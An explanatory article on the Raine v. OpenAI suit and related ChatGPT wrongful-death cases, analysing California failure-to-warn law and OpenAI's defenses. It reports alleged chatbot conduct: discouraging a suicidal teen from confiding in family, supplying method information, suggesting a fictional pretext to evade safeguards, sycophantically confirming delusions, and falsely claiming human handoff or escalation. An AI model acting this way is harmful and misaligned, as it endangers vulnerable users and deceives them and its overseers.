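# Raine v. OpenAI and the 2025 ChatGPT wrongful-death lawsuits over failure to warn

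## The lawsuits and the duty to warn

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a California lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released in May 2024. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI is responsible for his death, in part because it knew GPT-4o could harm vulnerable users and did not warn them or their families. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, over four deaths and three mental-health crises.

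All eight suits include a claim for failure to warn, which alleges that a maker is liable because it did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or could have known about. California's courts developed the rules for such claims in cases about asbestos, medicines and machinery. According to the lawyers who brought the November suits, no product liability case over a chatbot had gone to trial when those suits began, so nobody yet knows how well these rules fit chatbots.

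Matthew and Maria Raine filed case CGC-25-628528 in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. The *Complaint* (2025), written by their law firm, Edelson PC, names as defendants three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whom the Raines cannot yet identify. It makes seven legal claims. Four are product claims: design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are a wrongful death claim, a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, and a survival action, which covers the claims Adam himself would have had. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, revises the account of the facts and keeps all seven claims.

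### What a plaintiff has to prove

The Raines bring both forms of failure-to-warn claim that California allows, strict liability and negligence. Strict liability holds a maker liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless, while negligence requires proof that it failed to take reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instructions, known as CACI, list what a plaintiff must prove for each claim. The table compares *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) with *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025).

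| Point to prove | CACI 1205, strict liability | CACI 1222, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The defendant made, distributed or sold the product | Same |
| Knowledge | The risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, at the time of sale or distribution | The defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, of the danger |
| Danger | The risk was a substantial danger in intended or reasonably foreseeable use or misuse | The product was dangerous, or likely to be, in reasonably foreseeable use or misuse |
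| Users' awareness | Ordinary consumers would not have recognized the risk | The defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that users would not realize the danger |
| Warning | The defendant did not warn or instruct adequately | Same |
| Reasonable conduct | Nothing to prove | A reasonable maker in the same position would have warned |
| Harm | The plaintiff suffered harm | Same |
| Cause | The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm | Same |

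The knowledge requirement limits strict liability for failure to warn. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a maker can defend itself with evidence that nobody could have known of the risk at the time. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court held makers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in the field, whatever their own staff knew, and presumed that they know the results of new research. The relevant date is harder to choose for GPT-4o because OpenAI supplied the model continuously and, the Raines allege, changed its safety instructions along the way. A jury might have to consider both what experts accepted in May 2024 and what they had learned by the following spring.

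A maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that users already know about. The Raines argue that ordinary teenagers and parents could not have foreseen emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm from a chatbot that OpenAI marketed as having built-in safeguards. The Judicial Council of California notes that juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate, so a judge will be reluctant to dismiss a claim early if the only dispute is whether OpenAI's existing notices were good enough.

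In a strict liability claim, the plaintiff first has to produce evidence that the injury happened during intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The burden then moves to the maker to prove that the user misused the product. Misuse defeats the claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. If it was one of several causes, jurors may consider it when they divide up the fault.

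Causation looks like the hardest point for the families to prove. A maker is not liable if the injury would have happened even with a proper warning, as a California appeal court said in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010). The Raines say that adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use of GPT-4o, and would have made Adam more skeptical of it. Both claims depend on what people would have done, and Adam, whose choices matter most, cannot testify.

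A glass baking dish shows how the claims differ. Suppose a cook takes the dish from a hot oven and sets it on a wet counter, where it shatters and cuts the cook's hand. The cook could claim design defect, which means that the dish's design was unsafe, whatever warnings came with it. Under one test, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), jurors ask whether the dish performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. Under another, they weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits. The cook could also claim negligent design, but would have to show that the maker was careless in designing the dish, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* requires.

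Now suppose that no better glass exists. The cook can still sue for failure to warn, because nothing on the box said to rest a hot dish on a dry cloth. The knowledge requirement for strict liability is met because experts on glass had long accepted that sudden cooling can break it. Against a negligence claim, the maker can also argue that such breakages are serious but rare, that its competitors print no such advice, and that nobody reads a box covered in warnings about remote hazards. If the jurors agree that a prudent maker would have left the advice off, the negligence claim fails. The strict liability claim can still succeed, because the California Supreme Court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that the reasonableness of a failure to warn doesn't matter in strict liability.

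In practice, the strict liability and negligence claims for failure to warn overlap a good deal. The Judicial Council of California quotes reasoning, repeated in *Trejo v. Johnson & Johnson* (2017), that the strict liability duty covers a broader set of risks, so a jury that clears a manufacturer of strict liability has also rejected the negligence claim. The families still have a good reason to plead both, because strict liability applies to products and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, they will need the negligence claim.

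### Warning users and alerting others about a user

"Duty to warn" can also mean a duty to alert others about a particular person, and news coverage of OpenAI's legal troubles tends to confuse this with the duty to warn about a product. A product's maker gives everyone the same warning about it, so that people can decide not to use it or can use it carefully. In an alert, someone at OpenAI or an automatic system tells a parent, an ambulance service or the police that a particular user is in danger or is dangerous. OpenAI would need to have known something about Adam to owe an alert, but only about GPT-4o to owe a product warning.

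The Raines make two separate complaints about what OpenAI failed to tell parents. Under failure to warn, they say OpenAI should have told parents in general about the risks of GPT-4o and how to monitor a child's use of it. They also complain that no safety feature notified them about Adam's own messages, which their law firm, Edelson PC, pleads as a design defect. OpenAI's moderation system, an automatic classifier that scores messages for content such as self-harm, had flagged many of those messages. The Raines could win on one complaint and lose on the other.

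Other plaintiffs rely more directly on the duty to warn. Michigan Public (2026) reported on seven federal suits by families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI was negligent because it flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not report the shooter to the authorities. In a Florida case over a university shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling in either dispute would do little to settle whether OpenAI should have warned GPT-4o's users about emotional dependence.

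### The seven suits of 6 November 2025

The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project jointly filed the November suits, and the Lanier Law Firm joined them in the Shamblin case. Tech Justice Law Project had also worked on the original Raine complaint but no longer represents the family. The details below come from the lawyers' petition of 14 November 2025, which is public alongside the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which later brought the cases together. The harms are allegations, and "delusional disorder" is the lawyers' description of them.

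| Plaintiff | Person harmed, age | Alleged harm | Superior Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedric Lacey, parent | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | San Francisco |
| Christopher and Alicia Shamblin, parents | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | Los Angeles |
| Karen Enneking, parent | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | San Francisco |
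| Jennifer Fox, wife | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusional disorder | Los Angeles |

The petition is careless in places. It gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another; *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also gives 26. The petition also lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are both alive. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases*, the lawyers allege that the consequences for the three survivors as a group included involuntary commitment, damage to professional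 reputation and debt.

According to the petition, all seven plaintiffs and the Raines complain about the same model, GPT-4o, and about harm that arose in or after April 2025. All eight suits allege both failure to warn and design defect, each under strict liability and negligence. They all claim that OpenAI built GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence, for instance through memory of personal details and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when that is harmful. The four November suits over deaths also claim negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute substitutes for proof of carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the manslaughter law.

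The differences between these users matter more to the warning claims than the petition suggests. Only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were minors, so the argument that a warning would have prompted parents to step in is strongest for their families. In the six other cases, a warning would mostly have had to change the mind of an adult user, who may already have been losing touch with reality. A notice about suicide risk would not obviously have helped Brooks, whose alleged injury is delusion alone. Each plaintiff will have to say which warning was missing and what it would have changed.

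### From eight cases to 33

The petition of 14 November asked the Judicial Council to put the eight cases before one judge, a procedure California calls coordination. The lawyers expected OpenAI to answer each suit with a demurrer, a motion arguing that a claim fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. They feared that separate judges would rule on these motions inconsistently. They also wanted to avoid questioning the same witnesses eight times. They estimated that the cases needed sworn testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

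One of their main precedents, *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), concerned about 600 suits over breast implants. The trial court had refused to coordinate them, partly because the implants had different designs and came with different warnings. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning. In a coordinated proceeding, the judge can decide shared questions together and still separate out a case with unusual facts. Coordination does not require a joint trial.

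OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit, opposed it. The order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had sued ten weeks before the seven others and had the most to lose from waiting for them. OpenAI already had a motion to pause proceedings on the court's calendar for 19 February 2026.

Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. By then First County Bank and plaintiffs named DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray had filed four more suits, so the order covered 12 cases. Murphy left out a thirteenth because the court had no evidence that its parties had received proper notice. The San Francisco Superior Court also stayed all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, the parties could not file motions about evidence-gathering or pursue demurrers, which challenge the complaints.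 They still had to negotiate in good faith over evidence requests already under way.

The suits are coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The proceeding sits in San Francisco and also includes suits from Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over it.

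The proceeding has kept growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new private suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join it. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. By 1 December the proceeding held 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk. This is the simplest form of the causation argument, which no court has yet tested.

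In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to dismiss or pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg decided only that the state proceeding would not resolve every claim in the federal one, and did not rule on warnings. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026. The attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe.

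No ruling on a demurrer in the coordinated proceeding had come to light by early December 2026. Trial dates and settlements are harder to confirm because the proceeding has received little coverage and families can settle without announcing it. No court in these cases has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed its users a warning about GPT-4o, whether the notices it gave were adequate, or whether a better warning would have prevented any of the deaths.

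## The families' case: rushed testing and missing warnings

The families argue that OpenAI could have discovered GPT-4o's dangers before releasing it, and that it learned more about them afterwards but still didn't warn users. The Raines, who make this argument in the most detail, allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests to beat a competitor, instructed the model to keep talking with suicidal users, and collected months of data on Adam's decline without acting on it.

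### How Adam used ChatGPT

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish grammar. In October he used it to study California's rules for teenage drivers. He also asked about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to a career in medicine. Late that autumn he told ChatGPT that he felt lonely, anxious and unable to be happy. According to Edelson PC, it explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings further, but did not suggest that he see a professional.

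In December Adam wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. The Raines allege that by January 2025 it was also giving him information about suicide methods, sometimes with details of crisis services. They say it once suggested a pretext for asking such questions, which Adam then used. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m.

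Some of the replies that the Raines quote or describe did encourage Adam to get help. When he wrote that he intended to die that night, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out to someone. After one suicide attempt in March, it suggested that he seek medical attention.

Other replies allegedly pushed him away from his family. On 27 March, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered to help him work out whom he could safely tell or to keep the matter between the two of them. The Raines argue that the occasional referrals to crisis services did some harm, because they made ChatGPT look safer than it was.

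Adam died on 11 April, a few hours after his last conversation with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies that night showed it had recognized what he was preparing to do, and that it kept answering his questions.

### The launch date and the safety tests

The Raines allege that in spring 2024 Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They say OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman moved the release up to 13 May. According to Edelson PC, which cites unnamed reports, this left one week for safety tests that OpenAI had expected to take months.

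When safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, Altman allegedly overruled them personally. The Raines quote an unnamed employee who complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. They also say OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later called the testing "squeezed". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working to prevent AI catastrophes, left a few days later and said that safety had taken second place to products.

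All this supports the claim that OpenAI hurried, but it is weaker evidence that anyone there foresaw this particular harm. The preparedness team and Leike's team both worked on catastrophic risks, and none of the staff quoted by the Raines mentions emotional dependence or suicide. A jury would have to infer that a few more months of testing would have revealed these dangers.

The Raines have better evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card, a report on a model's safety tests. According to Edelson PC, the card suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o by making one harmful request at a time, with no follow-up. GPT-4o scored 100% in the category covering instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several rounds of messages, its score fell to 73.5%.

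The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o to hold long conversations but tested it almost entirely on short ones. OpenAI published the model's lower score on longer conversations after Adam's death, so the score does not prove what the company knew in May 2024. It may still help to show that the danger was knowable then, because OpenAI could have tested longer conversations with existing methods.

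On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions and that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade". In the amended complaint, Edelson PC argues that OpenAI must have found the problem either in the original tests or in the months that followed, and hid it either way. When OpenAI learned of the problem matters a great deal for the warning claims, because it could not have warned Adam if it learned only in the summer of 2025.

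### Changes to the instructions on suicide

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In their original complaint, the Raines blamed the rushed launch for contradictions in the Model Spec. They alleged that it told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. Edelson PC called this an impossible task, since ChatGPT had to refuse suicide requests without finding out whether a request was about suicide.

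A person who remembered a user describing a suicide attempt one day would treat a related practical question the next day as an emergency. GPT-4o had a memory feature that stored details from earlier chats, but the Raines allege that its instructions made it presume an innocent purpose each time a user asked such a question.

In their amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines describe a longer history and allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard on purpose. The table gives the three sets of instructions that Edelson PC quotes.

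| Date | Instructions to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Take extra care, try to prevent imminent harm, do not encourage or enable self-harm, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

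The February 2025 version also left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes because refusals interrupted conversations and reduced use of the product. They point out that OpenAI kept strict refusals for copyrighted material.

This moves their case from carelessness toward deliberate wrongdoing, which would support their demand for punitive damages. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* quotes the family's side as expecting to prove that OpenAI degraded its product's safety "with full knowledge" that people would die. The complaint does not yet contain evidence that strong.

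The quoted instructions are also less one-sided than the Raines suggest. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, but Edelson PC reads it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Urging a suicidal user to call a crisis line would not obviously have broken that rule. Both later versions told ChatGPT to direct users toward help, and the last one barred it from enabling self-harm. Many of the replies that the Raines quote would therefore have violated OpenAI's instructions. The Raines respond that the instruction never to leave the conversation undermined all the others.

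The Raines also link the February 2025 revision to Adam's heavier use, which allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The revision might help explain that growth, but it cannot explain how the dangerous conversations began, because the Raines say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam by January.

### What the moderation system flagged

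The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in Adam's chats. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, giving 181 of them a probability above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. Edelson PC also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's memory had stored that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

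According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems never acted on this information by ending a conversation, notifying Adam's parents or insisting on human help. Yet the systems did block other requests. When Adam asked for an image of a famous public figure, GPT-4o refused and cited OpenAI's content policy.

The figures are limited evidence of what OpenAI knew. The last photograph Adam sent, on the night he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, so the system could miss clear danger. Edelson PC does not explain how it obtained the scores. If the lawyers ran Adam's chats through OpenAI's moderation software after his death, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, not what it had recorded at the time. The Raines also do not allege that any employee read the flagged messages.

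The flags on one teenager's account are also weak evidence about GPT-4o as a product, though similar patterns across thousands of accounts would be strong evidence. The Raines allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024. That phrase means their lawyers expect to find the evidence but do not claim to have it yet.

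### What the Raines wanted OpenAI to disclose

The Raines allege largely the same dangers in both failure-to-warn counts. They claim that users could become psychologically dependent on GPT-4o, that it could produce harmful content despite its easily bypassed safety features, and that minors faced special risks. In October they expanded the negligence count, arguing that a reasonable company would also have told users, families and regulators that its protections weakened during normal conversations and that it no longer prohibited discussions of suicide.

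The Raines say that adequate warnings would have included:

- clear age restrictions
- a prominent notice about the risk of dependency
- an explicit warning against using GPT-4o as a substitute for human relationships
- detailed guidance for parents on monitoring a child's use

The families say they could not have foreseen the risks because OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as a safe tool for homework, phrases such as "I understand" imitated human empathy, and parents could not see their children's chats. They argue that OpenAI did know of the risks, and quote Altman's remarks that teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

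The Raines do not say when Adam should have seen these warnings, though the timing would have affected how much they helped. In September 2024 he was a student asking chemistry questions, with little reason to think a notice applied to him. A reminder in late autumn, when he began to describe his loneliness, would have been more relevant. By late March he was telling ChatGPT that only it knew of his suicide attempts, and a warning would have had to overcome a strong attachment.

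The amended complaint points to one possible wording for a warning. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts with a message that begins "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need" and then directs the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A warning like this appears when the user needs it, but it interrupts the conversation, so it is partly a change to the product's design.

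The argument about Adam's parents is stronger because it does not depend on changing Adam's mind. His chats referred to suicide from December 2024 onward, so if a warning had led his parents to monitor the chats, they would have had about four months to act. The Raines say they discovered ChatGPT's role only by searching his devices after he died.

Adam's parents have not explained how a warning would have reached them, and a notice on Adam's screen might not have. OpenAI could have required a parent's consent when he opened the account, or publicized the risks widely. If a parent was paying for his subscription, which he had from at least January 2025, OpenAI could also have warned that parent through it. The complaint doesn't say what his parents already knew about his use of ChatGPT or what rules they set at home. They can testify about both, and OpenAI's lawyers will ask them to.

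### Adult users: Shamblin and Brooks

Six of the seven November suits extend the theory to adults. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and failed to intervene as he described his plan in real time. The Express Tribune's *Families sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT drove users to suicide* (2025) reports that CNN reviewed about 70 pages of his final conversation and thousands of earlier messages. In Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the family's lawyers allege that GPT-4o built an intense relationship of trust with him and isolated him from people he loved.

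The Shamblins also allege that ChatGPT falsely told Zane it was handing the conversation over to a human, according to a law firm's summary, McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI could have warned users that ChatGPT cannot transfer them to a person, which would be much more specific than a general notice about dependency. Someone who believes a trained human is about to take over has less reason to call a crisis line.

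Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and recipes since 2023. He had no history of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next few weeks, he alleges, it persuaded him that he had invented a revolutionary form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. It named the theory, recommended a paid subscription and helped him write warnings to security agencies. He spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days.

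Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy". When his brother suspected mania, it told Brooks he was not manic. He finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true near zero, and his belief began to collapse. He then asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI what had happened. It allegedly claimed it had escalated the conversation for review, which was false.

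These facts help Brooks on causation. He kept looking for a reason to doubt, and an answer from another chatbot gave him one, so a clear warning from OpenAI might have done the same. OpenAI can reply that he ignored his own brother. His case that OpenAI knew of the risk is also simpler, because OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". OpenAI said it had reversed the update, but Brooks alleges that the problem continued.

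His lawyers did not adapt the warning counts well to his case. The counts largely reuse the Raines' language about emotional dependency, harmful content and the limits of safety features, and never mention delusions. The lawyers ask for warnings about "unique risks to vulnerable consumers", but a man with no history of mental illness might not have thought this applied to him. He needed to know that ChatGPT could repeatedly confirm a false belief, and that asking it to check itself was no safeguard.

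The drafting is careless too. Tech Justice Law Project refers to Brooks as "her" several times, blames the design for the loss of an apartment when his story mentions no such loss, and once calls him "Allan Madden", apparently confusing him with another plaintiff, Hannah Madden. The lawyers can correct these mistakes, but they will still need to explain which warning would have helped Brooks.

They also argue that OpenAI cannot rely on its terms of use. They say the sign-up page had a large black "Continue" button beneath a faint line stating that the user agreed to the terms, which were on a separate page. Few users would notice a warning there. However, the lawyers describe the page as it looked in October 2025, and Brooks started using ChatGPT two years earlier.

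### Damages and compulsory warnings

The Raines seek damages for Adam's suffering before his death and for their own losses, including his companionship and the support he might have given them later in life. They also want punitive damages and a refund of his subscription, but don't specify a total amount. Brooks seeks compensation for financial loss and suffering, punitive damages and a refund. The Shamblins want money and a court order, according to Tech Justice Law.

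Damages alone would not require OpenAI to warn anyone, so the plaintiffs also ask for court orders. The table compares the main orders that Edelson PC requests for the Raines with those that Tech Justice Law Project requests for Brooks.

| Subject | Raine | Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Clear, prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Same |
| Marketing | No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | No marketing as a productivity tool without safety disclosures |
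| Alerts about a user | Tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Tell emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs |
| Access | Age verification, parental consent and parental controls | No request |
| Design | End conversations about self-harm or suicide methods; refusals that users cannot circumvent | Reduce psychological dependency; no false or misleading advice |
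| Oversight | Quarterly independent audits | Quarterly independent audits and yearly disclosure of internal safety tests |

Both complaints also ask the court to order OpenAI to delete models and training data built from certain users' conversations without appropriate safeguards. The Raines' request covers conversations with Adam and other minors. This could be the most expensive order the families seek, since OpenAI might have to retrain or withdraw models.

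The Raines ask the court to require warnings under California's Unfair Competition Law. This claim is separate from their product liability claims, so in principle they could win such an order even if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. But the warning they describe in their final list of demands covers only psychological dependency. Elsewhere they ask for "comprehensive safety warnings" without saying what the warnings should include. An order limited to dependency would leave out much of what they say OpenAI concealed, including that its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

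## OpenAI's defense and its changes to ChatGPT

In a filing of 25 November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They also said he had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of use. Since August 2025, OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and has given parents more control, but few of these changes warn anyone about the product itself.

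### Adam's history and the referrals to help

The filing is an answer, in which a defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defenses. Much of it relies on what Adam told ChatGPT. He wrote that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In his last weeks, he wrote that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. OpenAI also says he used other sources of information about suicide. On this account, ChatGPT was at most one influence on a teenager who was already at serious risk.

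The Raines' complaint supports part of OpenAI's defense. It quotes Adam telling ChatGPT, the day before he died, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. It also quotes a March conversation in which he said he had tried to let his mother notice an injury and she had said nothing. ChatGPT called her "the one person who should be paying attention" and told him he was not invisible to it. The Raines cite this exchange as an example of ChatGPT turning Adam against his mother, but OpenAI can cite it to argue that he sought help at home and got no response.

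OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The Raines call the crisis referrals perfunctory because ChatGPT often went on to answer his questions. If the number of referrals is close to 100, ChatGPT made about one for every four of the 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged, though the two sides may not have counted the same conversations.

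A referral to a crisis line also differs from a product warning, because it directs a user to help without warning him that ChatGPT's later answers may be dangerous or that he may become dependent on it. The referrals therefore do little to show that OpenAI gave the warnings the Raines wanted. They help OpenAI more on causation, since its lawyers can ask why Adam would have heeded a warning after disregarding so many suggestions to seek help.

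OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. On 17 December it added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. Until the full record is public, outsiders can't tell which side has quoted the chats more fairly.

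### The misuse defense

OpenAI says Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, in particular by saying his questions were for fiction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

The Raines reply that ChatGPT gave Adam the idea of presenting his questions as fiction. In March 2025, they allege, it offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was there for him if he had personal reasons. When it resisted his next question, he said he was building a character, and it answered. They also allege that on his last night he described his purpose without a fictional pretext, and ChatGPT told him, "I know what you're asking". If so, the fiction argument applies to some of the dangerous conversations but not the final one.

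OpenAI's lawyers, quoted in Futurism, attribute the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The word "unforeseeable" matters most because foreseeable misuse is not a complete defense to strict liability.

OpenAI will struggle to show that it could not have foreseen what Adam did. It says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and its terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards, so it had foreseen both problems. A way around the safeguards was also easy to find. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers posing as 13-year-olds got past ChatGPT's warnings by mentioning a presentation or school project. Their test came out in August 2025, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive.

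OpenAI's lawyers also argue that Adam's conduct contributed to the harm "in part", which could reduce the damages even if OpenAI is found liable. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said it blamed Adam for using ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

### Can terms of use count as a warning?

OpenAI cites rules on parental permission, self-harm and bypassing safeguards, according to Gizmodo, which relied on NBC News's report of the filing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes another term, under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. The table lists each term beside the Raines' position.

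| Term | What a user learns from it | The Raines' position |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 need a parent's permission | A parent should be involved, but not why | OpenAI did not verify ages, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 |
| No use for suicide or self-harm | OpenAI forbids this use | OpenAI had itself taken suicide and self-harm off the model's list of disallowed content |
| No bypassing of safeguards | Safeguards exist, and some people try to evade them | ChatGPT suggested the pretext, and the safeguards also failed in ordinary use |
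| Use at your sole risk; do not rely only on the output | Answers may be wrong | The undisclosed dangers included dependency and encouragement of self-harm |

The reliance term comes closest to a warning, and it would be a reasonable one for a student checking a chemistry answer. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that OpenAI also cites its FAQ page, which advises users to verify what ChatGPT says. But factual error was only a small part of the danger the Raines describe, since a user could check every fact and still become dependent on the chatbot.

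The permission rule gives OpenAI a better argument. If Adam had asked his parents, they would have had a reason to look into ChatGPT before he relied on it. But OpenAI relied on a teenager to ask and took his subscription fee without checking that he had, so the rule gave no warning to parents who never saw it.

OpenAI also cannot escape strict liability just by writing that people use ChatGPT at their own risk. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer's limit on its liability in the sales contract did not affect its strict liability for injuries. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and gives their heirs the same right if they die. The terms may still help OpenAI as evidence of what it told users, but they are weak as a contract that shifts the risk to Adam.

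A related defense, assumption of risk, applies when someone knowingly accepts a danger. Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues against applying it to harms caused by AI. It would fit this case poorly anyway, because OpenAI would have to show that Adam understood the dangers that the Raines say the company never disclosed.

### The August 2025 admission

OpenAI admitted in its blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The company said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many messages.

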